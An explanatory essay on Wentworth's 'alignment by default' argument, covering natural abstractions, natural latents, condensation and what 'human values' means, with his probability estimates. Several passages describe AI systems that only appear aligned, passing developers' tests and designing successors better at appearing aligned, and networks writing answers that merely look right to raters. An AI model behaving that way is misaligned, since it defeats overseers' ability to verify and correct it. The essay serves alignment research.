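# The argument that AI training finds human values because they are a natural abstraction

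## The 2020 argument: its steps and its probabilities

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence to pursue what people want. Much of the early writing treats it as very hard, because human values seem too intricate to write down and any training data captures them imperfectly. *Alignment By Default*, an essay John Wentworth posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2020, describes one way the problem might be easier. Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, suggested that "human values" may be a natural abstraction, meaning a concept that summarises what about one part of the world matters for predicting distant parts, so that many different learners converge on it. His standard example is "tree". If human values are like that, an AI that learns to predict the world will already have the concept, and further training will only have to pick it out. He gave the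 whole path about a 10% chance of working.

### Prediction, labels and proxies

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, and there are two main kinds. In learning by prediction, or unsupervised learning, developers give the network raw material such as text or photographs and adjust the numbers until the network is good at filling in what is missing or what comes next. Nobody labels the material as good or bad. A network that predicts text about kitchens, courtrooms and football matches has to represent something of how cooks, judges and referees behave. The part of the system that represents such things is its *world model*.

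In learning from labels, people attach judgements to examples, such as whether an answer is helpful. Training then pushes the network either to reproduce the judgements (supervised learning) or to behave in ways that earn good ones (reinforcement learning). Labels are expensive, so developers have far less labelled data than raw text. They usually train on prediction first and on labels second, and the second stage can reuse what the network learned in the first. Researchers call this reuse transfer learning, and Wentworth's argument depends on it.

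When a network processes an input, each of its internal units takes on a numerical value, called its activation. A concept has a *simple embedding* in the network if a short procedure can compute it from the activations, such as reading one unit or taking a weighted sum of a few. A fixed set of weights defines a direction in the space of activations.

A developer wants a system that serves people well, but the only labels they can collect are ratings, clicks or test scores. These are *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for the real goal. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises hard for the measure. For example, a hospital judged on its waiting times can shorten them by turning away difficult patients. Similarly, a network trained on human ratings can learn to write answers that look right to a tired rater.

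### Why values seemed too complex to specify

Wentworth wrote for readers who knew the older essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines an "Outcome Pump", a mindless device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, sets it to favour outcomes in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each added condition still allows other bad outcomes, because the owner also cares about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and other people's lives, and no short instruction covers all of these. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."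 He allowed that a full description of what a person cares about would be finite, though not small.

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) considers descriptions of human values that are almost right. A powerful mind with nearly every human value except boredom, the wish to avoid repetition, might spend the rest of time replaying one highly optimised experience. A mind that knew which feelings people enjoy, but not that those feelings should be about something real, would fill the future with the sensation of discovery without anything being discovered. Yudkowsky thought that more than one such omission would be fatal on its own, though not every one would. He also did not expect other minds to develop the missing values by themselves. Human boredom is a particular algorithm that evolution happened to produce, and most goal-seeking systems would explore for a while and then repeat the best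 option they had found.

None of this implies that an AI could not *understand* human values. In a note he added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objected to readers who took the earlier essay that way. He wrote that the complexity of human values matters for what people must get a superintelligence to want, and that he had never argued it would be unable to predict or understand those values.

Wentworth accepts most of this picture. His proposal does not require values to be simple or to appear in every possible mind. An AI would learn about human values, as it learns about trees, because they are part of the world it has to predict. It would learn their complex details from plentiful raw data while building its world model, and the scarce labels would only be needed to identify which part of that model represents human values.

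### Containing values and locating them

Four premises carry the argument:

1. Systems that predict the world efficiently use natural abstractions internally.
2. "Human values" is one of these abstractions, so such systems end up with a simple embedding of it.
3. Weak labels, too few or too noisy to define human values, lead further training to select that concept and not the proxy behind the labels.
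4. One AI aligned in this way can align its successors.

Wentworth starts from an extreme case in which a computer simulates every molecule in some group of people. He explains his reason for working this way in another post, which Rohin Shah summarised in the Alignment Newsletter (a digest of alignment research) in August 2020. Whatever is still difficult with unlimited data and computing power is the hard part of the problem. The simulation predicts everything the people do, including what they do because of their values. In one sense it has learned human values completely, since they are in the model exactly as they are in the physical people.

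But anyone who wanted to use those values, for instance as the goal of another system, would find only molecules in the simulation. They would still need a method for getting from the molecules to the values, which the simulation's predictive power does not provide. Wentworth calls supplying this method "pointing to" human values, and he thinks it is harder than learning them.

He then notices that the same is true of trees. A molecule-level model of a forest contains every tree but does not single out any of them. Yet neural networks trained on ordinary data often have a simple embedding of "tree", sometimes just the activation of one neuron.

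Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) give a concrete example in *GAN Dissection*. They studied image generators, which are networks trained on photographs to produce new pictures. In a generator trained on outdoor pictures of churches, they found internal units that were active exactly where the image showed trees. To test whether the match was a coincidence, they forced those units to zero. The trees disappeared and the buildings stayed. When they forced the units on at other spots in the image, new trees appeared there, in a style that suited the surroundings.

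"Simple" is relative here. In one layer of a dining-room image generator, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and one of the units Bau and colleagues chose as an illustration overlapped with the actual tables at only 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match. Objects tended to depend on several units together. These generators also learn to make convincing pictures, which is close to prediction but not quite the same task. Still, specifying a table with a few dozen units is very short compared with listing its molecules.

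Researchers have since gathered more evidence of this type under the name "linear representation hypothesis", the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025. The studies they review report directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, truthfulness and political leaning. They also report exceptions. Days of the week lie on a circle, the numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral, and one study found no linear representation for relations that texts seldom mention, such as which chief executive runs which company.

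The circles and spirals are evidence against the strict hypothesis that every concept is a direction, but they barely weaken Wentworth's argument, which requires only some short description of how to locate a concept in the model. The rare relations are more worrying, because they suggest that how easily a concept can be located depends on how often it appears in the training data. Human values probably appear often enough, since people constantly write about what they want and approve of, but it is unknown how far the result generalizes from simple factual pairs to something as broad as values.

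*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, cites an argument that training a network to predict the next word with gradient descent (the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the network) pushes it toward representing concepts as directions. Lee and colleagues caution that the theoretical guarantees they examined hold only for a network's last layer.

### From trees to values

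Wentworth's own argument for premise 1 does not depend on the details of any network. Most facts about a tree, such as the exact position of its molecules or the pattern of its bark, have no usable effect on anything far away, because random disturbances in between drown them out. Only a fairly short summary survives. A simulation with unlimited capacity could track every detail, but a real network has limited capacity, so it uses the summary. Since noise in the world determines which facts survive, different networks should arrive at roughly the same summary. Wentworth later put this argument into mathematical form.

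Premise 2 looks less promising at first because, if Yudkowsky is right, human values are a collection of heuristics that happened to help human genes spread, which does not sound like a natural concept. Wentworth replies that a tree is also a "complicated pile of organic spaghetti code", yet "tree" is a natural abstraction, so a thing can be messy inside and still have a simple summary.

He raises another difficulty himself, which is that trees and humans are objects, while values are a property of humans. He answers by comparing values to a tree's branching pattern, which is one of the components that the summary of a tree approximately splits into. He expects the summary of a human to split up in the same way, with values as one of the components.

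The least supported step in the argument is the one from objects to values. The success of networks with trees, tables and sofas is evidence about objects, and the argument extends it only by analogy to a property as abstract as values. Wentworth wrote that he "wouldn't put super-high confidence on all of this", and in later comments he said he was confident only about the inputs to human values, such as the people, trees and cars that humans care about.

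He nonetheless put the chance that a broad class of predictive systems ends up with a simple embedding of human values at about 70%. His largest source of doubt was how to think about properties of natural abstractions, which is the step from "human" to "human values". Another large source was the possibility that natural abstraction is the wrong way to think about the subject. Even in that case, he thought networks had a reasonable chance of embedding values simply, because they embed so many other complicated things simply. The 70% is therefore his estimate for the outcome that premises 1 and 2 predict, and it includes some chance that this outcome occurs even if the theory behind them is wrong.

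### Picking the concept out with weak labels

Even if a network has the concept of human values, training still has to make the system act on it, and training relies on labels. Any set of labels reflects the process that produced it, including the raters' mistakes and biases. With plenty of clean data, a network scores best by modeling that process and its errors, and the resulting system pursues the proxy.

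Wentworth asks what happens if the data are bad. *Alignment By Default* illustrates the idea with points so widely scattered that they are consistent with both the true centre, which stands for the proxy, and a second point some way off, which stands for real human values. Such data also fit many other things, so bad data alone do not help. But the network already has a concept of human values that scores well immediately, whereas it would need more training to model the raters' quirks, and the labels may be too noisy for it to learn them. The hope is that training settles on the existing concept.

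One reader who reviewed the post compared this to meeting a stranger who shares no language with you and points at two power outlets. You will assume the stranger means power outlets. "Places to keep a screwdriver away from" fits both examples equally well, but you wouldn't think of it.

The labels have to be good enough to favour the values concept but too poor to reveal the labelling process, and Wentworth granted that this range of quality may not exist. He expected most training objectives to fail, because even a little data would be enough to distinguish them from what people really want. He thought the path was plausible because developers try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to do roughly what they hoped for.

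Goodhart's law applies again here, this time to the developers' choice of systems. If they keep whatever *seems* to work, they select for systems that seem to work, even if those systems don't. Wentworth expected the path to fail mainly in this way. He called it deception, though he did not mean that the system must intend to deceive anyone, only that the process favours systems that look right over those that are. He put the chance of alignment by this path at 10–20%, assuming that values have a simple embedding.

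Researchers could also skip the labels, inspect the network, find the embedding of human values and use it directly. Wentworth discusses this under the name "microscope AI" and considers it reasonably plausible, but he cautions that nobody knows what kind of mathematical object human values are, so researchers might look straight at the embedding and not recognise it. An experiment with the board game Othello, described by Lee and colleagues, lends this worry some support. Researchers trained a network on records of Othello games, then used simple linear probes to try to read the state of the board from its activations. The probes were 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's. The network had tracked the board all along, but the researchers had first looked for it in the wrong terms. They could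 check their probes against the real board, whereas nobody has a comparable way to check a probe for human values.

Charlie Steiner had explored a similar idea in 2019. In his scheme, a single system learns from language and sensory data until both share one internal representation. Someone then gives it a phrase such as "human values", and the system uses the matching direction in that representation to measure how good a situation is. Steiner presented the scheme as a post-mortem. He thought it might help an AI interpret everyday wants correctly, but he could not see how the concept would hold up once the system optimised hard for it. Wentworth's version uses noisy labels instead of words, but its concept would be under the same optimisation pressure.

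### What the numbers come to

The estimates multiply in the obvious way. A 70% chance of a simple embedding, times a 10–20% chance that training then selects it, gives 7–14%:

0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07  
0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

Wentworth rounds this to about 10% for the short term and says "maybe half that in the long term", or roughly 5%. He does not derive the halving. If the halving reflects the extra risk in premise 4, it implies about an even chance that one aligned AI leads to lasting alignment.

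These are one person's judgements and can't be measured as frequencies, but the way they combine affects how much later evidence should change them. Certainty that networks have a simple embedding of human values would raise the short-term figure only from 7–14% to 10–20%, whereas certainty that weak labels select the concept whenever it is present would raise it to 70%. By Wentworth's numbers, then, most of the risk lies in premise 3, and discovering that AI systems know a great deal about human values should raise one's confidence only modestly.

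### Handing over to successors

The short-term figure covers one AI, or a handful at one time. People and AI systems will keep building more powerful AI, and each new generation has to be aligned too. Wentworth knew of two main ways to manage that. People could find a method reliable enough to reuse as systems grow stronger, or they could align a single AI of roughly human ability or above and have it work out better methods. Alignment by default would be partly luck, and he did not expect it to be reliable or to work at larger scale. Relying on alignment by default therefore requires the second way, which is premise 4.

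He supports it with an argument about how errors grow. An AI that tries to look as if it is doing what people want will design a successor that is even better at looking that way, and the gap between how the AI looks and what it does will widen with every generation. An AI that really pursues a basically correct model of human values has no such flaw to pass on. It may still make ordinary mistakes in designing its successor, but it will be aiming at the right goal.

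This is why Wentworth called success a best case and compared the path favourably with two better-known proposals. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from people's behaviour what they are trying to achieve, usually in the form of a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. Wentworth argued that human values are probably not a utility function, so such methods can at best approximate them. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is a proposal to imitate a person who can pass questions to assistants, each of whom has assistants of their own, and so on. He wrote that at best it yields something as well aligned as a human at the head of an enormous bureaucracy. He thought his own path was plausibly more likely to work than either proposal if the growth of errors turns out to be the main obstacle to long-term alignment.

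A reviewer of the post thought the comparison was biased and suspected that Wentworth had looked harder for flaws in the other approaches than in his own. The reviewer also pointed out that IRL could recover true human values if it started with the right idea of what sort of thing they are. Wentworth answered that he was comparing only best cases, and he agreed that he had meant only versions of IRL that learn a utility function. With that concession, his claim is only that the best case for his approach is better than the best case for some versions of the others. It leaves open how often any of them would come close to its best case.

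In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah broadly shared the optimism about natural abstractions and expected networks to learn a lot about what people care about, but he doubted that human values were the right target. He argued that current human values do not settle every situation, as the disagreements among moral philosophers show, and that an AI that locked them in would probably drift away from people as the world and their values changed. He preferred to aim training at something like "be helpful", which also seemed to him a natural abstraction and more likely to stay beneficial through such changes.

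Whichever concept training aims at, nobody could be certain afterwards that the system had learned to pursue it. A system that pursues human values and one that has learned to appear to would both pass the tests developers use to choose between them, and the path includes no mechanism for detecting deception. Wentworth remarks that a sure way to tell the two apart would already be most of a solution to the alignment problem. People would be relying on an AI whose alignment they could not confirm to design the next one, a prospect he called "scary".

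## What makes a concept a natural abstraction

Wentworth's argument depends on "tree" being a natural abstraction and not just a convenient human label. The general version, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, is that the world has natural abstractions, many kinds of learner find them, and everyday human concepts are among them. Wentworth has since worked on an exact version of the idea, originally because he wanted a tool that could find the natural abstractions in a trained network and check them against human concepts.

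### Information that survives at a distance

Wentworth's slides *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* start with a gas modeled as tiny billiard balls in an insulated box. If you are wrong about one ball's position by an amount too small to measure, you will be slightly wrong about the angle of its next collision, and more wrong about the one after that. Before long, your original list of positions doesn't help you predict where any ball is. But you still know the total energy, because collisions transfer energy between balls without changing the total. The total energy is therefore the only part of the original information that helps you predict the gas much later.

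Distance in space has a similar effect. Someone across a workshop can tell how fast a gear is spinning, but not how one of its atoms is vibrating.

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem makes this more exact. It takes its name from the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose information about a starting point X₀ passes through stages X₁, X₂ and so on, each depending only on the one before. The mutual information I(X₀; Xₜ) is the number of bits that stage t carries about the start. It can never rise along the line, and it can't fall below zero:

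I(X₀; X₁) ≥ I(X₀; X₂) ≥ I(X₀; X₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

The amount of information must therefore level off. After that, whatever information is left passes through further stages almost perfectly, since the rest was lost in earlier stages.

The theorem does not determine how much information survives. In a universe where information was copied perfectly, all of it would. The claim that distant parts of our universe depend on each other only through fairly short summaries is empirical, and it is one of several claims that the hypothesis combines.

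| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Short summaries capture most of what matters at a distance | Observation of our universe |
| Many different learners draw their concepts from the same small stock of information | Comparing learners |
| The concepts in that stock are separate items and do not shade into one another | Mostly comparing learners, with some help from mathematics |
| A general learner can pick up any of these concepts when it becomes relevant | Comparing learners |
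| Humans and neural networks are both learners of this kind | Experiments on people and networks |
| If a concept meets certain conditions, one learner can translate it from another's concepts | Proof |

The theory has made the most progress on the last row, the only purely mathematical one. The argument about human values depends at least as much on the empirical rows, so a proof of the last row's claim should not make anyone much more confident in it overall.

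### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. When a doctor explains a fever and a cough by an infection, the infection is a latent variable. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a *natural latent* as a latent variable that satisfies two conditions. The conditions relate the latent variable, Λ (capital lambda), to two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂.

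*Mediation* means that once you know Λ, neither part tells you anything more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

*Redundancy* means that you can work out Λ from either part alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation ensures that Λ includes everything the two parts have in common, and redundancy ensures that it includes nothing else. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure it from any small chunk of the gas, and once you know it, studying the molecules in one chunk doesn't help you predict the molecules in a distant chunk.

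Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for error. For redundancy, they require H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each part Xᵢ, where H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the entropy, or average number of bits of uncertainty, that remains about Λ after seeing that part, and ε is a small number. A weaker form of redundancy, for systems with many parts, requires only that you can still recover Λ when any one part is missing.

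Whether something is a natural latent depends on the choice of parts. A single dog might have three legs, so you can't learn from it that dogs usually have four. You can learn this from a random thousand dogs, or from a different random thousand. The general properties of dogs are therefore roughly a natural latent over large groups of dogs, but not over individual dogs.

### A coin with two possible biases

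Take a coin that lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, with both biases equally likely, and flip it 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips, X₂ the last 500, and Λ the bias. Mediation holds exactly, because once you know the bias, the first 500 flips don't help predict the last 500.

To check redundancy, count the heads in one half. A 30% coin gives 150 on average and a 70% coin gives 350. In both cases the standard deviation is

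√(500 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 10.2

The midpoint, 250 heads, is nearly 10 standard deviations from either average. If you guess the bias by checking which side of 250 the count falls on, you will be wrong less than once in a billion billion tries. You can therefore identify the bias from either half, so the bias is a natural latent to an extremely good approximation.

If you flip the coin only twice and treat each flip as one part, mediation still holds but redundancy fails. If you see one flip land heads and guess the 70% coin, you will be right only 70% of the time. Your uncertainty about the bias has dropped only from 1 bit to 0.88 bits. No other variable satisfies both conditions exactly. The two flips disagree 42% of the time, so a constant is the only variable that each flip always determines on its own. Knowing a constant does not make the flips independent, since two heads come up with probability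 0.29, whereas two independent fair flips would give 0.25.

In the example of 1,000 flips, the result of flip 17 is a definite fact, but it fails redundancy, because someone who has seen the last 500 flips can work out the bias and still guess flip 17 with only 70% accuracy. It also fails mediation, because knowing flip 17 leaves the bias uncertain, so the two halves are still informative about each other. The combination of the bias and flip 17 passes mediation but still fails redundancy. An observer who modeled the coin with that combination would predict as well as anyone else, but including flip 17 would tell them nothing more about the other half.

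### What the 2025 theorem guarantees

The observer who tracks flip 17 is a mild example of an old problem, which Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Two models can make identical predictions but contain quite different concepts. An AI that predicts the world as well as people do might therefore have no concept that corresponds to "tree".

Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can rule this out. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same two parts of the world. Call Alice's latent variable A and Bob's B. The theorem assumes that:

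- Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂.
- They make the same predictions about those parts: P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model). They may disagree about everything else.
- Each latent satisfies mediation, so each model fully explains how the two parts are related.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's,

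A = g(B), or equivalently H(A | B) = 0,

whatever latent Bob happens to use, if and only if A also satisfies redundancy. In other words, natural latents are exactly the concepts that she can be sure of finding in Bob's model.

To prove the first direction, suppose A is natural. B satisfies mediation, so it must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. That information includes A, because A can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, so B must contain A. To prove the converse, suppose Alice has her guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, which satisfies mediation because once you know X₁, there is nothing more to learn from it about X₂. The guarantee then implies that A is a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so A is also a function of X₂ and therefore satisfies redundancy.

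In the coin example, Alice might track the coin's bias while Bob tracks both the bias and the result of flip 17. Alice's concept is a function of Bob's, since the flip can be ignored, but Bob's is not a function of hers because it includes a result she doesn't track. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so the two concepts are the same up to relabelling.

Small errors in the conditions lead only to small errors in the translation. If Bob's latent misses mediation by ε₁ bits and Alice's misses redundancy by ε₂ bits, the uncertainty left in the translation is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂. Wentworth and Lorell apply this bound to a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether most flips in each batch were heads. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, mainly because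 the coin might be close to fair. The theorem therefore implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, this result is close to what Wentworth's original argument requires. If a human concept is a natural latent over some parts of the world, any AI that predicts those parts as people do, and that explains how they are related, contains enough information to reconstruct the concept. The result does not depend on how the AI works or what goals it has.

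The theorem falls well short of showing that a trained network contains a simple embedding of a given concept. The natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only when each of the two parts determines the value of some quantity and the parts are independent given that value, and many pairs of things are not related in that way. The theorem also describes ideal reasoners, which networks are not. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to represent natural latents, since these are the smallest variables that satisfy mediation, but they offer this as an unproven intuition.

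For the argument about values, the theorem's most important gap is that "a function of" places no limit on the amount of computation required. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stored Alice's concept after scrambling it with one of these, the theorem would still count it as present in his model, even though nobody could read it out. Wentworth has agreed that his earlier results had the same weakness and said that he had made the encoding of abstractions his main topic. The 2025 theorem does not address this weakness, so it gives much more support to the claim that an AI will contain the information in a human concept than to the claim that the concept will be easy to locate.

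### A discrete set of concepts

Even if learners all draw on the same information, they could divide it up differently. You can measure a gear's speed or temperature from any patch of it, but you can also measure speed times temperature, speed squared times temperature, or any of a continuous range of such mixtures. If every learner settled on a different mixture, they would have trouble understanding each other. The hypothesis therefore includes the claim that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set that contains speed and temperature but not their mixtures. Wentworth compares learners to people who may take different books from the same library shelf but don't decide which books are on it.

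For a single gear, the definition of a natural latent does not separate speed from temperature. The natural latent over patches of the gear is the pair (speed, temperature), and the theory treats any reversible recoding of the pair as the same latent. Interactions with the rest of the world distinguish such quantities. Suppose two cylinders of gas push against each other through a movable piston. Their pressures become equal, but their temperatures may stay different. If the cylinders instead exchange heat through a fixed wall, their temperatures become equal, but their pressures may stay different. A learner who meets both arrangements therefore has a reason to keep pressure and temperature as separate concepts.

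A discrete set of concepts can still be enormous. Three-legged grey dogs have their own shared properties, and so does every other subset of dogs you could name. No learner can store a concept for each subset, and the theory does not yet include a rule for which concepts a learner will keep.

Wentworth's quick test for whether a concept is natural is whether people can learn it from a few examples. A one-megabyte picture consists of 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible pictures, and "dog" could in principle refer to any way of sorting them into two piles. Learning an arbitrary sorting would take a label for practically every picture, but small children learn "dog" from a handful of labeled examples. Each yes-or-no label can at best halve the number of candidate sortings, so five labels can single out one from at most 32. The child must therefore have narrowed the possibilities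 to a very short list before hearing the word, and different children must have arrived at similar lists, or they would mean different things by it.

This is good evidence that people share a stock of concepts, but weaker evidence that minds in general do, because children have similar brains and similar surroundings, and the test cannot separate the effects of the two. Children who learn "dog" also already know a good deal about animals, legs and fur, so their speed depends on many earlier concepts. "Dog" is also an easier case than "fair" or "good".

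### Objections to the theory

All of these definitions depend on how you divide the world into parts. If two particles are always close together and on the same side of a line, you can tell which side from either particle's position, so that information is redundant. But you can also describe the pair by its midpoint and the gap between the particles. Then you can tell the side only from the midpoint, so the information is no longer redundant, even though the particles haven't changed.

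Wentworth replies that physics strongly favours some divisions over others. Things mostly affect their neighbours, so it is more reasonable to divide the world into small regions of space and time than to use variables that mix several distant regions. This rules out many strange descriptions, but physicists often use midpoints and gaps, which also mix regions, and nobody has yet stated a rule that separates reasonable divisions from unreasonable ones. The 2025 theorem does not provide one, because it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on X₁ and X₂.

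Another weakness of the early results was that they described only the limit of infinite distance. A gear's speed matters across a workshop, but in another galaxy it is as irrelevant as the vibration of one atom. If everyday concepts are useful only at middling distances, a theorem about the limit may miss them. Wentworth accepted this and later said that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem improves on the early results because it applies to finite parts of the world and includes explicit error bounds.

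A newer difficulty concerns information that no single part contains. You can't tell from one atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" is not redundant across atoms. The weaker form of redundancy, in which you may leave out only one part, asks for too little, because you could lose most of the atoms and still recognise the dog. A compromise is to require that a random 2% of the atoms be enough, but information can be hidden so that any 2% sample reveals it and any smaller sample reveals nothing, which breaks the straightforward version of the theorem. Researchers working on natural latents treat the problem as open.

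*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the hypothesis itself, not the mathematics. It argues that systems share concepts almost entirely because the systems are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", however long it studies a colourful world. Different goals can also lead to different concepts. In a game on a 6 × 6 grid of black and white squares, suppose one player scores for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another scores for making the outer rim white and the middle black. If both have limited memory, the first will probably form the concept "top half" and the second "outer rim", and neither has any use for the other's concept. According to the essay, defenders explain away each such case by adding a condition, until the hypothesis applies only to systems with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, which makes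 it nearly trivial.

One defender, replying under the essay, accepted only the condition about surroundings. The defender argued that senses do not have to match, because humans cannot see infrared light or radio waves but found both concepts useful once they could build detectors. Constraints and goals do not have to match either, as long as they reward fairly general abilities. Weak or specialised systems may each use a different part of the common set of concepts, but highly capable ones should use nearly all of it, because other ways of reasoning are either wrong or extremely inefficient. The defender added that the idea would be clearly refuted if capable systems with different goals failed to converge.

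This reply keeps the hypothesis from being trivial, but it also makes it harder to test, since a failure to converge can always be blamed on a lack of ability. Another reader pointed out that if both players use the same board, each has to predict what the other will do next, so the first player needs the concept "outer rim" after all. Similarly, an AI that learns to predict people has a reason to learn the concepts that guide human behaviour, including any that exist only because of human senses and goals. The argument about values can therefore hold even if the essay is right about minds in general, but only for an AI that has to predict humans.

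### Condensation and the first tests

Critics also complained that there were few experiments. Wentworth has always said the hypothesis is empirical, and in 2021 he expected to test it soon. Two years later he had run only some simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits. He explained that he was still unsure of the right definitions, and that a large experiment with the wrong ones could easily measure the wrong thing.

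The most active theoretical work in 2026 concerns *condensation*, a related theory by Sam Eisenstat. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains it by imagining an information desk. The clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks, and each notebook has tags that list the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk has to fetch. Suppose that questions about flowing water and about animal populations both require differential equations. If the notebook for each topic had its own chapter on the equations, the clerk would have to fetch that material twice for a visitor who asked both questions. If the equations have their own notebook, with both tags, the clerk fetches them only once.

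In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables and the answers are observed variables. The cost of a set of questions is at least the joint entropy of their answers, which is the number of bits needed to record them all without repetition. A condensation is *perfect* if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions. Eisenstat proved that if two condensations of the same data are both close to perfect, their latent variables approximately correspond. For the 1,000 coin flips, a good condensation has one notebook for the bias, tagged for every flip, and a small notebook for each result.

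A natural latent is a special case of condensation that has only one shared notebook and a private one for each part. Condensation also allows notebooks that serve some questions and not others, which seems closer to how people use concepts such as "animal", "dog" and "poodle". But Demski points out that condensation also ignores how much computation is needed, so a concept may again be present but unreadable. In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski (2026) notes that both theories assume the two agents already agree on a few observed variables.

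It is also unclear how many real situations the theorem covers. *Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) gives an example with biased dice, in which each observation is the sum of two rolls and each die contributes to many observations. Two good models of these data should agree on the bias of each die. Eisenstat calls for less artificial examples, and doubts that the colours in an ordinary visual scene meet the theorem's conditions. One reason is that two sets of concepts match cleanly only if the concepts are well separated in scale, and a tree is not much bigger than its branches. In such cases, Eisenstat expects each concept in one model to correspond to a small group of concepts in the other, which would be weaker agreement than Wentworth's argument assumes. If "human values" matched a handful of an AI's concepts, each mixed with other things, a developer would have to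 find the right combination.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) reports what seems to be the first attempt to compute the condensation score for real language models. Kirchner compared several ways of extracting concepts from a network's activations, including a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time, and principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Random directions served as a control.

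On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score, and the other methods did much worse. It also did best on the opening words of children's stories. Principal component analysis did best on a task where the shared concept was a choice among 50 words, a kind of choice that a few rare yes-or-no features describe badly. On random stretches of web text, no method did noticeably better than storing every word separately.

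Kirchner cautions that this last result does not mean web text lacks shared concepts. The experiment treated each position in a stretch of text as one observed variable, but there is no reason for the fifth word, say, to play a particular role across random stretches. Grammatical units might work better. This is a practical example of the objection about the choice of parts, since the theory depends on dividing the data correctly and gave no result when the experimenter had to choose a division without guidance.

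The experiments also don't test the central claim, that two good sets of concepts found independently will turn out to be the same. They show only that the score ranks methods sensibly. Kirchner suggests testing the claim directly by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing the concepts they find. In a September 2026 talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat still described the partial match between the representations of different networks, and between those and human concepts, as an empirical observation without a theory to explain it.

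## What "human values" refers to in the argument

Premise 2 of Wentworth's argument is that systems trained to predict the world end up with a simple embedding of "human values". That phrase has at least four meanings, and the premise is much more plausible for some of them than for others. Wentworth has also explained the phrase in different ways over the years.

### Four meanings

Suppose a town plans to cut down an old oak to make room for a clinic. Ana and Ben live next to the tree, and both care about it and about their neighbours' health. The things people care about, such as the tree and health, are *inputs to human values*. Ana would keep the oak and Ben would build the clinic because they *weigh* the same inputs differently. In the narrow sense, a person's values are their way of weighing these inputs.

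Ben also has a *notion* of his own values, meaning his beliefs about them, and it can be wrong. He thinks he is unsentimental, but after the tree comes down he is miserable for weeks and realises that it mattered to him more than he had thought.

Ana's parents and teachers taught her that only a selfish person puts a nice view ahead of sick people. She may repeat this rule and feel guilty about breaking it, yet still want the oak to stay. Wentworth uses "*goodness*" to mean such rules, which people spread by telling one another what they should value.

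### What the 2020 essay claimed

*Alignment By Default* makes a claim about values in the narrow sense. Wentworth expected that humans "have values" in "roughly the same way that trees 'have branching patterns'". A branching pattern is a property of a tree, and a way of weighing things is a property of a person. The inputs, such as the oak Ana cares about, don't fit this comparison because they are not properties of the person.

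Two other passages support this reading. Wentworth's largest doubt was how to think about properties of natural abstractions. This would hardly matter if he meant only trees, cars and other things people care about. He also wrote, when discussing microscope AI, that finding a few neurons for human values would leave the alignment problem "basically solved". Finding the neurons for trees and cars would not solve it, because an AI also has to know what people want done about them.

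### How Wentworth restated it

One reader of the essay took it to mean that evolution had made human values into a summary of some part of the world. Wentworth replied that he meant people's notion of their values. The values themselves, he wrote, are a pile of heuristics inherited from evolution. People also have a model of those heuristics, and the phrase "human values" refers to the model, because words refer to the models in people's heads. He claimed that this model is a natural abstraction of the heuristics. Roughly, it captures the information in one person's values that helps predict the values of people far away.

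A summary of that kind would include what most people share, such as love of their children and dislike of pain, and leave out whatever is peculiar to one person. An AI with only this summary could guess that Ana and Ben both care about the oak, but not which of them would give it up. To guess that, it would also need a summary of each of them, based on many of their choices.

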